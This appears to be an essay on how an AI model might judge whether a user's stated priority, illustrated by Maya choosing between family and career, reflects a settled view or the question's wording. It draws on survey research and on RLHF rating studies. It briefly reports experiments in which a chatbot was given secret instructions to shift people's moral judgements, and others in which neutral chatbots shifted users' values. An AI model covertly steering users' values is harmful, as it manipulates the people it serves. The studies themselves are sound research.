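A single answer can sometimes show more than two matching ones. Suppose the assistant has one version of its question that pulls people towards career and another that pulls them towards family. Write D = 1 for the career version, D = 0 for the family version, and Y = 1 for the answer "career". Maya gets the career version and says "family":

1. Her answer gives Y(1) = 0.
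2. Frame monotonicity requires Y(1) ≥ Y(0), so Y(0) must also be 0. She would have said "family" to the other version too.
3. She is therefore consistent, and by the consistency principle she prefers family.

If a frame pulls everyone the same way, a person who answers against the pull would give the same answer under either version. The assistant doesn't have to ask her the second version, so carryover isn't a concern. It also doesn't need to assume frame exogeneity, which matters only for turning many people's answers into percentages.

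An answer that goes with the pull is much less informative. In the privacy example, 65% of customers consent under opt-out. Of every 65 who consent, 40 would also have consented under opt-in and 25 would not, and the company can't tell them apart. So the assistant should decide beforehand which answer most needs to be reliable, and ask the version that pulls toward the other answer.

Maya asked for a letter accepting the promotion. Making her acceptance conditional on fixed hours would depart from that request, so the assistant should want good evidence that she puts family first. If she has already mentioned working hard for the promotion, it could ask, "You said you worked hard for this promotion. Which matters more to you, advancing in your career or time with your family?" This wording favors "career", so if she says "family", the assistant has a reason to suggest the condition. If she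 says "career", the assistant would write the letter she asked for, but it shouldn't store "career over family", because the wording may have produced her answer.

This conflicts with the earlier advice to start with a balanced question. A balanced question is fairer to Maya, but it doesn't push her toward either answer, so she can't show her consistency by resisting a push. Asking the balanced question first and the career version second can't easily provide both benefits, because of carryover.

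The same reasoning works with more than two versions. In their *Online Appendix* (2018), Goldin and Reck consider frames that differ in how strongly they pull people towards an answer. If everyone who resists a strong pull would also resist a weaker one in the same direction, only the strongest frame on each side matters. Once Maya has said "family" to the version that pulls hardest towards career, the assistant would learn nothing more from milder versions. This requires the assistant to know which version pulls hardest and that it pulls everyone in the same direction.

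### When the pull differs between people

Frame monotonicity fails if some people move in the opposite direction from everyone else. Goldin and Reck call them frame-defiers. In the privacy example, a defier would share her data only if sharing were not the default. Maya might say "family" because she feels the assistant is pushing her to take the promotion, or because the reminder of how hard she worked makes her think of the evenings she lost to it. In either case, she might have said "career" to the version that favors family.

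A few defiers hardly affect a survey but can badly mislead an assistant. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that 10% of the customers in the privacy example are defiers. The company would still see 40% consent under opt-in and 65% under opt-out if the customers divided like this:

| Type of customer | Share | Under opt-in | Under opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently consents | 30% | Consents | Consents |
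| Consistently refuses | 25% | Refuses | Refuses |
| Follows the policy | 35% | Refuses | Consents |
| Defies the policy | 10% | Consents | Refuses |

Now 55% of customers are consistent, and about 55% of those (30/55) prefer to consent, so the original estimate of 53% was nearly right. But a quarter of the people who consent under opt-in are defiers, as are two in seven of those who refuse under opt-out. Someone drawing conclusions about individuals would wrongly call these defiers consistent.

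Goldin and Reck show that defiers always bias the estimate for consistent people towards one half, so any majority among consistent people is at least as large as estimated. Defiers affect estimates for the whole population more. If as many as 35% of customers were defiers, only 5% would consistently consent and nobody would consistently refuse. The share of all customers who prefer to consent could then be anything from 5% to 100%.

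Nobody can observe defiers directly when each person chooses only once. Goldin and Reck did check groups of employees, and found that every group joined the pension plan more often when the company enrolled them automatically. A group that joined less often would have contradicted frame monotonicity. The company behind an assistant could run the same check on its users, but it could still miss defiers in a group where more people switched the other way.

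Even the average direction can be difficult to predict. The privacy example comes from *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), in which Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked members of an online panel whether they would accept messages about further health surveys. Only 48.2% agreed when they had to tick a box saying "Notify me", but 96.3% did when they had to tick "Do NOT notify me" to refuse. These versions differed in both the default and the wording, so Johnson and colleagues also tested versions that separated the two.

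With the default held constant, the negative wording raised agreement by 21 to 23 points when people used a tick box. In a second experiment, which offered "yes" and "no" buttons, it lowered agreement by 12 to 18 points. The samples were small, with fewer than 300 people in each experiment, and some people may have misread the double negatives. But a designer who used the tick-box result to predict the effect of the negative wording on the buttons would have got the direction wrong. An assistant that relies on intuition to judge whether a question leans towards career could make the same mistake.

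### How much three matching answers show

Suppose the assistant is unsure which answer a question's wording encourages, so it asks Maya three versions in the same conversation. She says "family" each time. She may have endorsed that answer before the conversation, guessed the same way each time, or made up an answer to the first version and repeated it from memory. How strongly the agreement supports the first explanation over the other two depends on how likely three matching answers would be under each.

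The figures below are invented. They show how the reasoning works and are not estimates from any study.

- **Prior endorsement: 0.80.** Even someone with a settled view may misread a question or take it in an unusual sense. If each answer had a 93% chance of matching her view, independently of the others, all three would agree about 80% of the time.
- **Guessing: 0.25.** Three coin flips come out the same a quarter of the time.
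- **A view made at the first question and remembered: 0.75.** Having just said "family", she will probably say it again.

Suppose the assistant starts with no reason to favour any of the three, so each has a probability of one third. Bayes' rule says to multiply each starting probability by the chance of three matching answers, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one. Because the starting probabilities are equal, they cancel out. The total is 0.80 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.80, and the new probabilities are:

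- prior endorsement: 0.80/1.80 = 0.44
- guessing: 0.25/1.80 = 0.14
- made at the first question and remembered: 0.75/1.80 = 0.42

Prior endorsement, guessing and remembered construction began equally likely. After the agreement across versions, prior endorsement is 3.2 times as likely as guessing but only 1.07 times as likely as remembered construction, so agreement is much stronger evidence against guessing than against construction. An assistant that stored "family over career" as something Maya already believed would more likely be wrong than right, because the probability of prior endorsement is less than one half.

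The next table shows how the result changes with the circumstances, again using invented figures.

| What the assistant observes | Prior endorsement | Guessing | Made and remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three matching answers in one conversation | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Three matching answers, spaced out | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Six matching answers in one conversation | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Three answers that don't all match, in one conversation | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

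The second row supposes that the assistant waits long enough between questions for Maya to forget some of what she said. This cuts the chance that a remembered construction produces three matching answers from 0.75 to 0.40. Prior endorsement is then about twice as likely as construction. Because construction explains the agreement less well, prior endorsement and guessing are both more likely than in the first row, though guessing only slightly. Prior endorsement gains less if waiting also gives a settled view time to change. If the chance of three matching answers under prior endorsement fell from 0.80 to 0.70, the probability of prior endorsement after three matching answers would be 0.52 instead of 0.55.

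Asking more questions in the same conversation is a poor substitute for waiting. In the third row, doubling the number of versions almost rules out guessing but leaves construction at 0.42. That result is based on Maya having the same chance of repeating a remembered answer each time. In practice, doubling would probably do worse, since each repetition gives her another chance to memorise her answer.

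The last row shows that the probability of a prior endorsement falls from 0.33 to 0.17 if Maya's three answers don't all match. This is a bigger change than the rise to 0.44 when they do. Disagreement can therefore be stronger evidence that a user has no settled view than agreement is that she has one, but only if the versions really ask the same question.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. Because Maya's choice is important and unfamiliar, the assistant might start with a probability of 0.60 for construction and 0.20 for each of the other two. Three matching answers in one conversation would then raise the probability of prior endorsement only from 0.20 to 0.24.

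An answer that goes against the question's emphasis is evidence against construction, because a constructed answer tends to follow that emphasis. Suppose the assistant asks only the version that emphasises career. Someone who has long put family first says "family" 90% of the time, someone guessing says it 50% of the time, and someone constructing an answer says it 40% of the time. With equal starting probabilities, one "family" gives 0.50 for prior endorsement, 0.28 for guessing and 0.22 for construction. On these invented figures, that single answer lowers the probability of construction more than three matching answers do.

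The 40% figure is probably too low for Maya, who mentioned her daughter minutes earlier and may construct the answer "family" from that, whatever the question emphasises. If the figure were 75%, the probability of construction would be 0.35, and the assistant would learn only a little more than it did from the three matching answers.

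## Whether firmly held values survive changes of wording

Those figures are based on the assumption that, if Maya has a settled view, each of her answers will match it 93% of the time, however the assistant words the question. But if people with settled views change their answers with the wording as readily as everyone else, a change in her answer is poor evidence that she has no settled view.

The assumption that firmly held values survive changes of wording dates back to at least the 1940s. The American pollster Hadley Cantril wrote in 1944 that people whose thinking on a subject is "solidly structured" will probably give the same answer however an interviewer asks. Stanley Payne went further in 1951, writing that even when a question leaned heavily to either side, "if people feel strongly their replies should come out about the same". He thought wording would sway only opinions that had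 not yet formed. Krosnick and Schuman, who quote both men, list several other survey researchers who agreed, including George Gallup.

A search found only three studies that had tested whether firmly held views are less affected by how a question is asked, and their results were mixed. One found slightly larger effects on topics that people knew or cared little about. Another found that interest in the topic made no difference. In the third, the order of the answers affected weak attitudes no more than intense ones, though it had a slightly larger effect on people who had never heard of the issue.

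Krosnick and Schuman still had good reasons to expect Payne to be right. Firm attitudes tend to be more extreme, so a slightly stronger or weaker word shouldn't change anyone's answer from yes to no or from no to yes. Firm attitudes also come to mind more easily, so people rely less on the question for hints about what they think. And people who feel strongly are known to resist persuasion, so an argument included in a question should affect them less.

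### Krosnick and Schuman's test

Between September 1974 and April 1984, the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center ran 27 split-ballot experiments in telephone surveys of American adults. After the main question, everyone answered a follow-up about how strong their feelings were, how much the issue mattered to them when voting for Congress, or how certain they were. Four experiments used two of these measures, making 31 tests. For each, Krosnick and Schuman compared how much changing the way the question was asked affected people with firm attitudes and everyone else.

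In 15 tests the effect was larger among people with weaker attitudes, as Payne would have predicted, and in the other 16 it was larger among people with firmer ones. When Krosnick and Schuman combined the experiments, the average effect was 0.4 percentage points larger among people with firm attitudes, a difference that could easily be due to chance (z = 0.24, p = 0.82). The standard error was therefore about 1.7 points, so the true average difference could plausibly be 3 points or so in either direction. But the median effect of changing a question was 11.5 points, so people with firm attitudes were clearly still affected by such changes.

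The individual results varied a great deal:

| What changed | Measure of firmness | Effect among people with firm attitudes | Effect among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forbid" or "allow" speeches, 1983 | Certainty | 17.0 points | 18.9 points |
| The same, 1984 | Intensity | 21.7 | −0.1 |
| Order of the abortion questions, 1979 | Certainty | 10.1 | 28.1 |
| The same, July 1983 | Certainty | 25.0 | 22.0 |
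| Agree/disagree or a choice of two causes of crime, late 1982 | Intensity | 28.6 | 20.9 |
| Order of the answers about oil, late 1982 | Certainty | 8.9 | 18.3 |
| Middle answer on marijuana penalties, 1976 | Intensity | 9.5 | 23.2 |

When Krosnick and Schuman repeated the 1979 abortion experiment three times with the certainty measure, wording affected more certain and less certain people about equally. They concluded that the first result was probably luck. It had seemed to clearly confirm the old assumption that wording affects firmly held views less, and a measure of importance had given the same result.

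On the oil question, hearing "used up" last affected both groups about equally when measured in odds, multiplying the odds of choosing it by about 2.4 among the very certain and 2.2 among the rest. In percentage points, the effect was twice as large among uncertain people, which also seems to favour Payne. But few of the very certain thought the oil would run out, so their percentage had little room to fall.

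The one consistent exception was the middle answer. In all three experiments that offered one, people with weaker attitudes were much more likely to choose it, by an average of 17.2 points (z = 4.80). Krosnick and Schuman thought this was a special case because people think more about issues they care about, which tends to push their views away from the middle, so fewer of them want a middle answer. Of the other 28 tests, only 12 went the way Payne expected.

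Flaws in the follow-up questions could explain this result, though some evidence counts against that. A single question about certainty is a crude measure, and people answered it after the main question, whose wording might have influenced their answer. But similar measures predict which attitudes resist persuasion and last over time, and the same follow-ups worked well in the middle-answer experiments. Answers to the follow-ups also rarely differed between the two versions of the main question. Krosnick and Schuman checked whether only moderately committed people were sensitive to wording, a pattern that comparing two groups could miss, and found no sign of it.

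They also asked the same people both versions, several months apart. Adding a counterargument to a question about compulsory union membership changed the result by 8.5 points among people with strong feelings and 7.6 points among the rest. Two similar runs asked about the causes of crime, with the two versions in opposite orders. The effect was slightly larger among people with weaker feelings in one run and among people with stronger feelings in the other. None of these differences between the groups was statistically significant.

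A more serious limitation for Maya is that none of these measures records whether a person held her view before the interview. Someone can feel very certain of an answer she has just formed. The experiments therefore test whether feeling certain of an answer makes it less likely to change when the question is reworded, which is close to the assistant's question but not identical.

### Other ways to measure firmness

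Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998) tried better measures in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*. They measured people's attitudes in several ways, waited three weeks, and then varied the questions that came before the target question. On one of the two issues, the earlier questions had a significantly larger effect on people with weak attitudes. There was a similar result in a second experiment, which measured how closely an attitude was tied to the person's other attitudes. In the third, attitude strength predicted resistance when the researchers combined several questions about different aspects of it, but not when they used a single question.

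This suggests that Krosnick and Schuman's single follow-ups may have missed something, at least for the influence of earlier questions. But *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?* (Bassili and Krosnick, 2000) tested a wider range of effects and added measures such as how quickly people answered and how extreme their views were. Different measures predicted resistance to different effects, and no measure predicted resistance to all of them. Combining the measures did not produce a reliable predictor either. Bassili and Krosnick concluded that the effects have different psychological causes and that what researchers call "strength" is several separate things.

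The successes so far are specific to particular measures and particular effects:

| What predicted resistance | What it helped people resist |
|---|---|
| Strong feelings, or an issue's importance to the person | The pull of an offered middle answer |
| Close ties to other attitudes, or several measures of firmness combined | Earlier questions, in some of Lavine and colleagues' experiments |
| Agreement between a person's feelings and beliefs | Leading questions about past behaviour |
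| Not being indifferent to the issue | "Forbid" and "allow" |

The third result comes from a 1981 study by Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin, which Krosnick and Schuman discuss. The fourth is Hippler and Schwarz's finding about a proposal to spread salt on snowy streets. Krosnick and Schuman found no such pattern for certainty, and note that the salt finding may be an artefact of the method.

Some of the differences in how much people's answers change with wording may have little to do with conviction. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. They found that the order of the two answer choices affected responses most when the question was hard to understand, especially among people with the least education. An assistant may therefore make Maya's answers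 more consistent by writing short, plain questions than by finding out how strongly she feels.

Even if Maya says she is very sure of her answer, the assistant should still check whether it changes with the wording. Koriat and Adiv (2011) describe certainty and speed of answering as among the best predictors of whether an attitude is stable and hard to change. But an attitude can last for years and withstand argument while the answers it produces still depend on how the question is worded. Maya's certainty would be a reason to expect her to put family first next month too, but it wouldn't show that she would have done so under a different wording.

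### How a firm view can give two answers

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering a question into four stages. A person interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, uses them to reach a judgement, and turns that judgement into one of the available answers. A change of wording may affect only the last stage, in which case the person holds the same view but fits it to stronger or weaker wording.

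Suppose Maya decided years ago that her family should usually come first, though she would still take a good opportunity at work. She says yes when asked whether time with her family is her priority, but no when asked whether her career comes second, because "second" sounds as if she no longer cares about it. Her answers logically conflict even though she has a clear view, because neither question let her express it well.

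The 1983 results on "forbid" and "allow" suggest that many people with firm views are in this position. Of those who were very certain, 31.3% would not allow speeches against democracy but only 14.3% would forbid them, so at least 17% would have said no to both questions.

Krosnick and Schuman took their results as a reason to doubt this kind of explanation. If the verbs differ only in force, people with extreme views should be unaffected. People who are certain tend to be more extreme, so the wording should affect them less on average. This argument has some weight, but a person can be certain of a moderate position. Holleman later found that questions using either verb measure the same attitude, which also makes it more likely that people were translating one view into different answers.

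People with a firm view can also give different answers when that view involves two conflicting values. *Carryover effects in attitude surveys* describes a survey that asked 1,174 people about six issues, after earlier questions on either related or unrelated matters. The related questions had a larger effect on people who said their beliefs about the issue were both mixed and important to them. People's later comments suggested that the earlier questions had changed how they thought about the issue. This fits the idea that people with well-developed but conflicting views have plenty of reasons on each side, so an earlier question can bring one side's reasons to mind.

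Maya may well be one of these people. She has probably thought for years about being a good mother and doing well at work, and she may fully endorse both. Reminders of her daughter or her hard work could then change her answers more than they would change the answers of someone who cares little about either. If so, she holds both values firmly but has no settled ranking of them.

The question about letting Japan restrict American imports may show something similar. Asking first about America's own right to restrict imports shifted answers by 30.7 points among people who were very certain and 22.7 points among the rest. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but one would expect it if some people were firmly committed to evenhandedness and the earlier question reminded them of it.

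### The same assumption in AI training data

AI researchers have recently adopted the idea that real preferences survive rewording. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's replies and the model learns to produce replies that score well. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these ratings may not reflect preferences at all. Besides non-attitudes and constructed preferences, they identify two other categories. Measurement artefacts result from a problem with the task, such as a rater misreading the reply. Genuine preferences reflect a person's values or tastes, though they may not be fully formed.

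On their account, genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, predict what people do, and fit with their related attitudes. Inconsistency across wordings suggests a constructed preference. In their stricter formal version, a person who has a preference should give the same answer under two equivalent conditions with probability close to 1.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested consistency across wordings using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests, from 0 to 100. They used software to score how similar the requests were and kept pairs that scored at least 0.70 out of 1 and had been rated by the same person. Only seven pairs qualified. One researcher judged that three of them made the same request in different words, which gave 281 cases in which one person had rated both versions.

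In 70.8% of these cases, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other. They differed by 16 to 30 points in 12.5% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

| Pair judged equivalent | Within 15 points | More than 30 points apart | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 89.0% | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
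| Finding security flaws in an app | 63.3% | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 58.2% | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

The harmless pair about Goldman Sachs raises the overall consistency because nearly everyone rated both requests close to zero. That agreement shows little about how people handle difficult judgements. In the other two pairs combined, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in about 23% of cases. The security pair's two averages are almost identical even though more than a fifth of people rated its two requests very differently, because some ratings went up and others went down.

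It is doubtful that the pairs are equivalent. One of the Goldman Sachs requests is about which degrees are common among senior executives, and the other is about where the chief executive went to college. These are different questions, though about equally harmless. One security request rules out exploiting the flaws, while the other is for "detailed steps" without that limit, which a careful person could reasonably find more worrying. The reactor requests are closer in meaning, but "maximize reactor power output" may sound more like an engineering goal than "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms". The similarity score can't settle these doubts, because another pair passed the cut-off even though the researchers themselves treated its two versions as different. One version was about a school's records of pupils' grades, and the other was about pupils' personal details.

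The dataset also has no case of a person rating the same request twice, so there is no way to tell how much the ratings would have varied without rewording. Ratings can vary a lot even when nothing is reworded. In a different dataset, PRISM, one person saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because they can't think of a preference that would explain it. That is sensible, but the label then depends on their judgement of the content as well as on the person's answers.

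They acknowledge most of these problems, including that a large difference could come from a real but unstable preference. They also surveyed 15 people, of whom about 13% changed their ratings by 15 points or more when the wording changed. Their evidence shows that raters often treat similar requests differently. Because the study had no independent measure of genuine preferences, it doesn't show that the consistent raters had them or that the inconsistent ones lacked them.

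When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority view of whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. If Krosnick and Schuman's results carry over to these ratings, some of the people removed had firm views. At least 17% of the people who were very certain about speeches would have failed a check based on "forbid" and "allow", which suggests that the probability of someone with a firm view passing such a check is not close to 1.

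### What a changed answer is worth

With the earlier invented figures, three answers that did not all match lowered the probability that Maya had a prior endorsement from 0.33 to 0.17. This assumed that someone with a settled view would give three matching answers 80% of the time. Suppose the versions differ more in force or emphasis, so that such a person would give matching answers only 60% of the time, with the other figures unchanged. A mismatch would then lower the probability only to 0.29, and matching answers would raise it to 0.38 instead of 0.44.

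A changed answer may still be some evidence that Maya's view is unsettled. Krosnick and Schuman's comparisons mostly show only net effects, so they could miss people with weak attitudes who switch back and forth for no particular reason. Other research they cite found that weakly held attitudes are less stable over time. But if Maya's view is unsettled, her answers might have changed even if the assistant had repeated the same words, as about half of people's answers did in the interviews that Zaller and Feldman cite. The rewording would then have done little to reveal that her view was unsettled.

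The assistant can learn a little more by offering a middle answer. In the 1976 experiment on marijuana, 82.8% of people with strong feelings still took a side when the interviewer offered a middle answer, compared with 61.9% of the rest. If the same held for family and career, Maya would be about 1.3 times as likely to choose "family" from a list that includes "Both matter about equally" if she felt strongly. Her choice would be weak evidence of strong feelings, but the assistant needs only one question to get it.

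If she changes her answer, the assistant has good reason not to store "family over career", since a different wording would have led it to store something else. But the change is no reason to discard what she said about missing her daughter or wanting the promotion, since she could have meant both. A draft that accepts the job and asks about the hours would take both into account.

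## Influences that every version of the question shares

Maya may also give the same answer every time because of something all the versions share. If the assistant asks her three differently worded questions about family and career, all three come from the same assistant, raise the same two values and invite her to reflect on them. All three also follow a conversation in which she said she misses her evenings with her daughter. If any of these moves her towards "family", it can do so whichever version she gets.

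In an invented example, Maya rates her priorities on a scale from 0 (career matters far more) to 10 (family matters far more). That morning, she would have answered 4.5, slightly favoring her career. The conversation raises her answer by 2 points, and the wording of the question raises or lowers it by half a point.

| Version | That morning | Effect of the conversation | Effect of the wording | Answer |
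|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards career | 4.5 | +2 | −0.5 | 6 |
| Balanced | 4.5 | +2 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Leans towards family | 4.5 | +2 | +0.5 | 7 |

All three answers favour family. The assistant can compare them only with one another, and the differences correctly show that the wording has a small effect. Suppose her answer to version *i* is b + s + fᵢ, where b is her view that morning, s is the shared influence and fᵢ is the effect of that version's wording. The difference between any two answers is then fᵢ − fⱼ, so s cancels out, even if the assistant asks thirty versions.

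This problem is separate from carryover. If Maya forgot each answer immediately, there would be no carryover, but she would still say "family" three times because the same conversation would precede each question. She would even count as consistent in Goldin and Reck's sense.

The assistant can vary some of the influences that the versions share. For example, it could ask on a day when the user hasn't mentioned her daughter. But any question that asks her to compare family and career will bring both to mind, and every version will still come from the assistant.

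### A neutral conversation that shifted people's values

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot can change the values people report even if the chatbot isn't trying to change them. They randomly assigned 200 American adults to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a control group, 50 to each. In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma from someone seeking advice online, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Only the second round involved AI.

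One of the dilemmas was similar to Maya's. The writer had to choose between taking a better-paid, more senior job in another city and staying in one that he and his partner liked. In the other two, a young man's own plans conflicted with his family's wishes or needs.

The chatbots had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and help people reason about what to recommend, but not to recommend anything, argue for any value or settle the dilemma. The instructions named no values. Every conversation opened with the same message, which asked for the main things worth weighing. People could move on after sending five messages or after ten minutes.

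The questionnaire described various people and asked participants how similar they were to each one, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). It is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts values into four broad groups. Openness to change and self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power, concern a person's own interests, while conservation and self-transcendence concern relations with others. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating, so that someone who rated everything highly wouldn't seem to prioritise everything. They then subtracted the score for the social values from the score for the personal ones.

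All four groups began slightly on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, the three chatbot groups had crossed to the personal side. Compared with the change in the control group, their scores rose by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. In standard deviations (d), these shifts were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentile. After the third round, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

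Most of the shift came from higher ratings for self-enhancement. Raw ratings for self-transcendence changed little, so people didn't report caring much less about others.

The averages shifted even though the questionnaire varied its questions, measuring each broad group of values with three to five different descriptions and never showing anyone the same one twice. Switching to a rival assistant might not help Maya either, because the three models come from different companies and still moved people's values in nearly the same direction. People's ratings of the chatbot's likeability, trustworthiness and quality also didn't predict whose values had shifted, so Maya's impression that the conversation was fair would be weak evidence that it hadn't influenced her.

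An assistant also can't safely correct for a shared influence unless it knows which way the influence pushes, and the direction can vary. In the invented example, the conversation pushed Maya towards her family because she had just been talking about her daughter. The chatbots in this experiment pushed people towards personal advancement, which for Maya would probably mean her career.

### What the control group can and can't isolate

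The control group read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma, on the same screen and under the same "thinking partner" label. Rahman and colleagues had combined responses from the three models into the text, which was about 350 words long and restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The control group then wrote advice and filled in the questionnaire like everyone else. Because both groups also saw the dilemma and read something an AI wrote, the difference between them must come from having a live conversation.

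However, a live conversation combines several influences. People typed out their own thoughts, read replies, and probably reflected more. They also spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second round than the control group. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the exchange itself from that of the extra time and reflection. The chatbots may also have raised considerations that weren't in the dilemma, which the fixed text was designed not to do. No group spent the extra minutes talking to a person or thinking alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the shift is specific to AI. Separating these influences matters less for Maya than for a psychologist, because an assistant that invites her to reflect brings them all together.

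The control group drifted towards personal focus throughout the session, so the gap between it and the chatbot groups narrowed only partly because people moved back towards where they had started. Between the second and third rounds, the control group's score rose by 0.11 points while the chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27, so about a third of the narrowing came from the control group. Perhaps writing advice or answering repeated questions about values moved everyone a little. If so, comparing the groups would hide that influence, just as comparing Maya's three answers hides what they have in common.

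The third round removed the chatbot but also introduced a new dilemma, so it can't show how long the shift would have lasted if people had kept thinking about the same problem, as Maya will until she sends her letter. The participants were also advising strangers. Rahman and colleagues suggest that people might talk longer and be influenced more when the dilemma is their own, but they did not test this.

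### Asking for reasons

Inviting people to reflect may change their answers even without a chatbot. In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) proposed that many values are like truisms, in that most people share and rarely question them. If so, people will have few reasons ready to support their values, and asking for those reasons might change how they rate the values. Ratings did change in the first experiment. In the second, they changed only when the researchers hadn't given people any supporting reasons.

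In the third experiment, Maio and Olson compared how well people's ratings predicted their related attitudes before and after they analysed their reasons. The later ratings were worse predictors, but only among people who tend to adjust how they present themselves to suit the situation ("high self-monitors"). Reflecting seems to have made their answers less informative. Bernard, Maio and Olson extended this work in a 2003 paper on introspection about reasons for values. Rahman and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that reflection can change people's reported priorities.

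These results may not apply to Maya. She has spent years arranging childcare around her job, so she has probably thought about why her family matters. She may be more like the participants who received supporting reasons, whose ratings didn't change. But the assistant doesn't know which kind of user it is talking to, and it invites reflection in the same way in every version of the question.

Wilson et al. (1995) suggested in *Effects of Introspecting About Reasons* that the answers might change because looking for reasons focuses people on whatever thoughts come to mind most easily. For Maya, those thoughts are likely to be about her daughter.

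Reflection can also make a value harder to shift. In *The vulnerability of values to attack*, Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) found that people who had come up with support for equality were less persuaded by a later message attacking it than people who had prepared no defence. If the assistant asks Maya why her family matters and then asks the version of the question that leans towards career, it could mistake her newly prepared defence for a ranking she has held for years.

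### Directed and neutral chats

Another recent experiment might seem to show that neutral conversations are harmless. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to change their rating. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

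| Type of chat | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral subject (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer again, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the immediate and later ratings were not statistically significant.

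Ratings hardly changed after the neutral chats. But a conversation about pets shows only that talking to an AI doesn't change people's views on an unrelated subject. The assistant would be talking to Maya about the same values it wants to measure.

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 Americans, before and after a conversation with a chatbot, whether the country should decrease or increase defence spending, on a scale from 1 to 8. Average support for spending fell by 0.25 points after a conversation with a neutral chatbot and by 0.44 after one with a chatbot that argued for less spending. It rose by 0.18 after a conversation with a chatbot that argued for more.

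So the average change with the neutral chatbot was more than half as large as with the chatbot arguing for less spending, but it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running several tests. Their breakdown by political group also seems to show that more people in the neutral condition raised their answer than lowered it, which is hard to reconcile with an average fall. Nobody answered twice without a conversation in between, so the change might have happened anyway. Rahman and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a neutral chatbot can move people's preferences, but their own experiment is much better evidence.

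### Evidence from outside the conversation

To detect a shared influence, the assistant needs to compare Maya's answers with something the influence couldn't have affected. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring values before a conversation, separately from it, or again after a delay.

The assistant could have asked Maya about several values when she first set it up. Suppose she had said in March, months before the offer, that family mattered more than career. If she says so again now, today's conversation can't have created that ranking. If she had put her career first in March, the assistant would have a reason to doubt her answer of "family" today, though her circumstances may have changed since then. Her March answer would also have been a response to a question, so she could have constructed it on the spot.

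One person's scores are also too noisy to reveal a shift as small as the one Rahman and colleagues found. In their preliminary study, the three forms of the questionnaire agreed reasonably well, with an average reliability of 0.76 for a single form. If that figure also held for the combined score, which had a standard deviation of 0.84, the difference between one person's scores on two forms would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points even if her values hadn't changed. The chatbots' average effect was only 0.31 to 0.43 points. An assistant that compared Maya's scores before and after a conversation could easily miss a real shift or see one that hadn't happened.

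The company behind the assistant can get around the noise by comparing groups. It could randomly invite some users to reflect before they answer the balanced question, and ask others the same question without the invitation. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.4 at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 100 people in each group. To also test whether an earlier question at setup affects the later answer, it could randomly vary that question too, which would make four groups.

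If 60% of the invited users say "family" and only 50% of the others do, then at least one in six of the invited users who say "family" (10/60) would not have said so without the invitation. The company couldn't tell whether Maya was one of them, but it would know to trust her answer less or to drop the invitation.

Even the uninvited users get a question about family and career from an AI. To measure the effect of the question itself, the company would need a group that it never asks, and it could compare that group with the others only on what people do. Health researchers have run many such experiments. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found that asking people what they intend or expect to do has a small effect on what they later do (d = 0.24). In a commentary, Rodrigues, French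 and Sniehotta (2016) point out that their own review of this research had reached a different conclusion, and they considered the case for using such questions in public health limited. A later review, Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues' *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (2020), covers 43 studies, including trials that randomly assigned people to answer questions or not.

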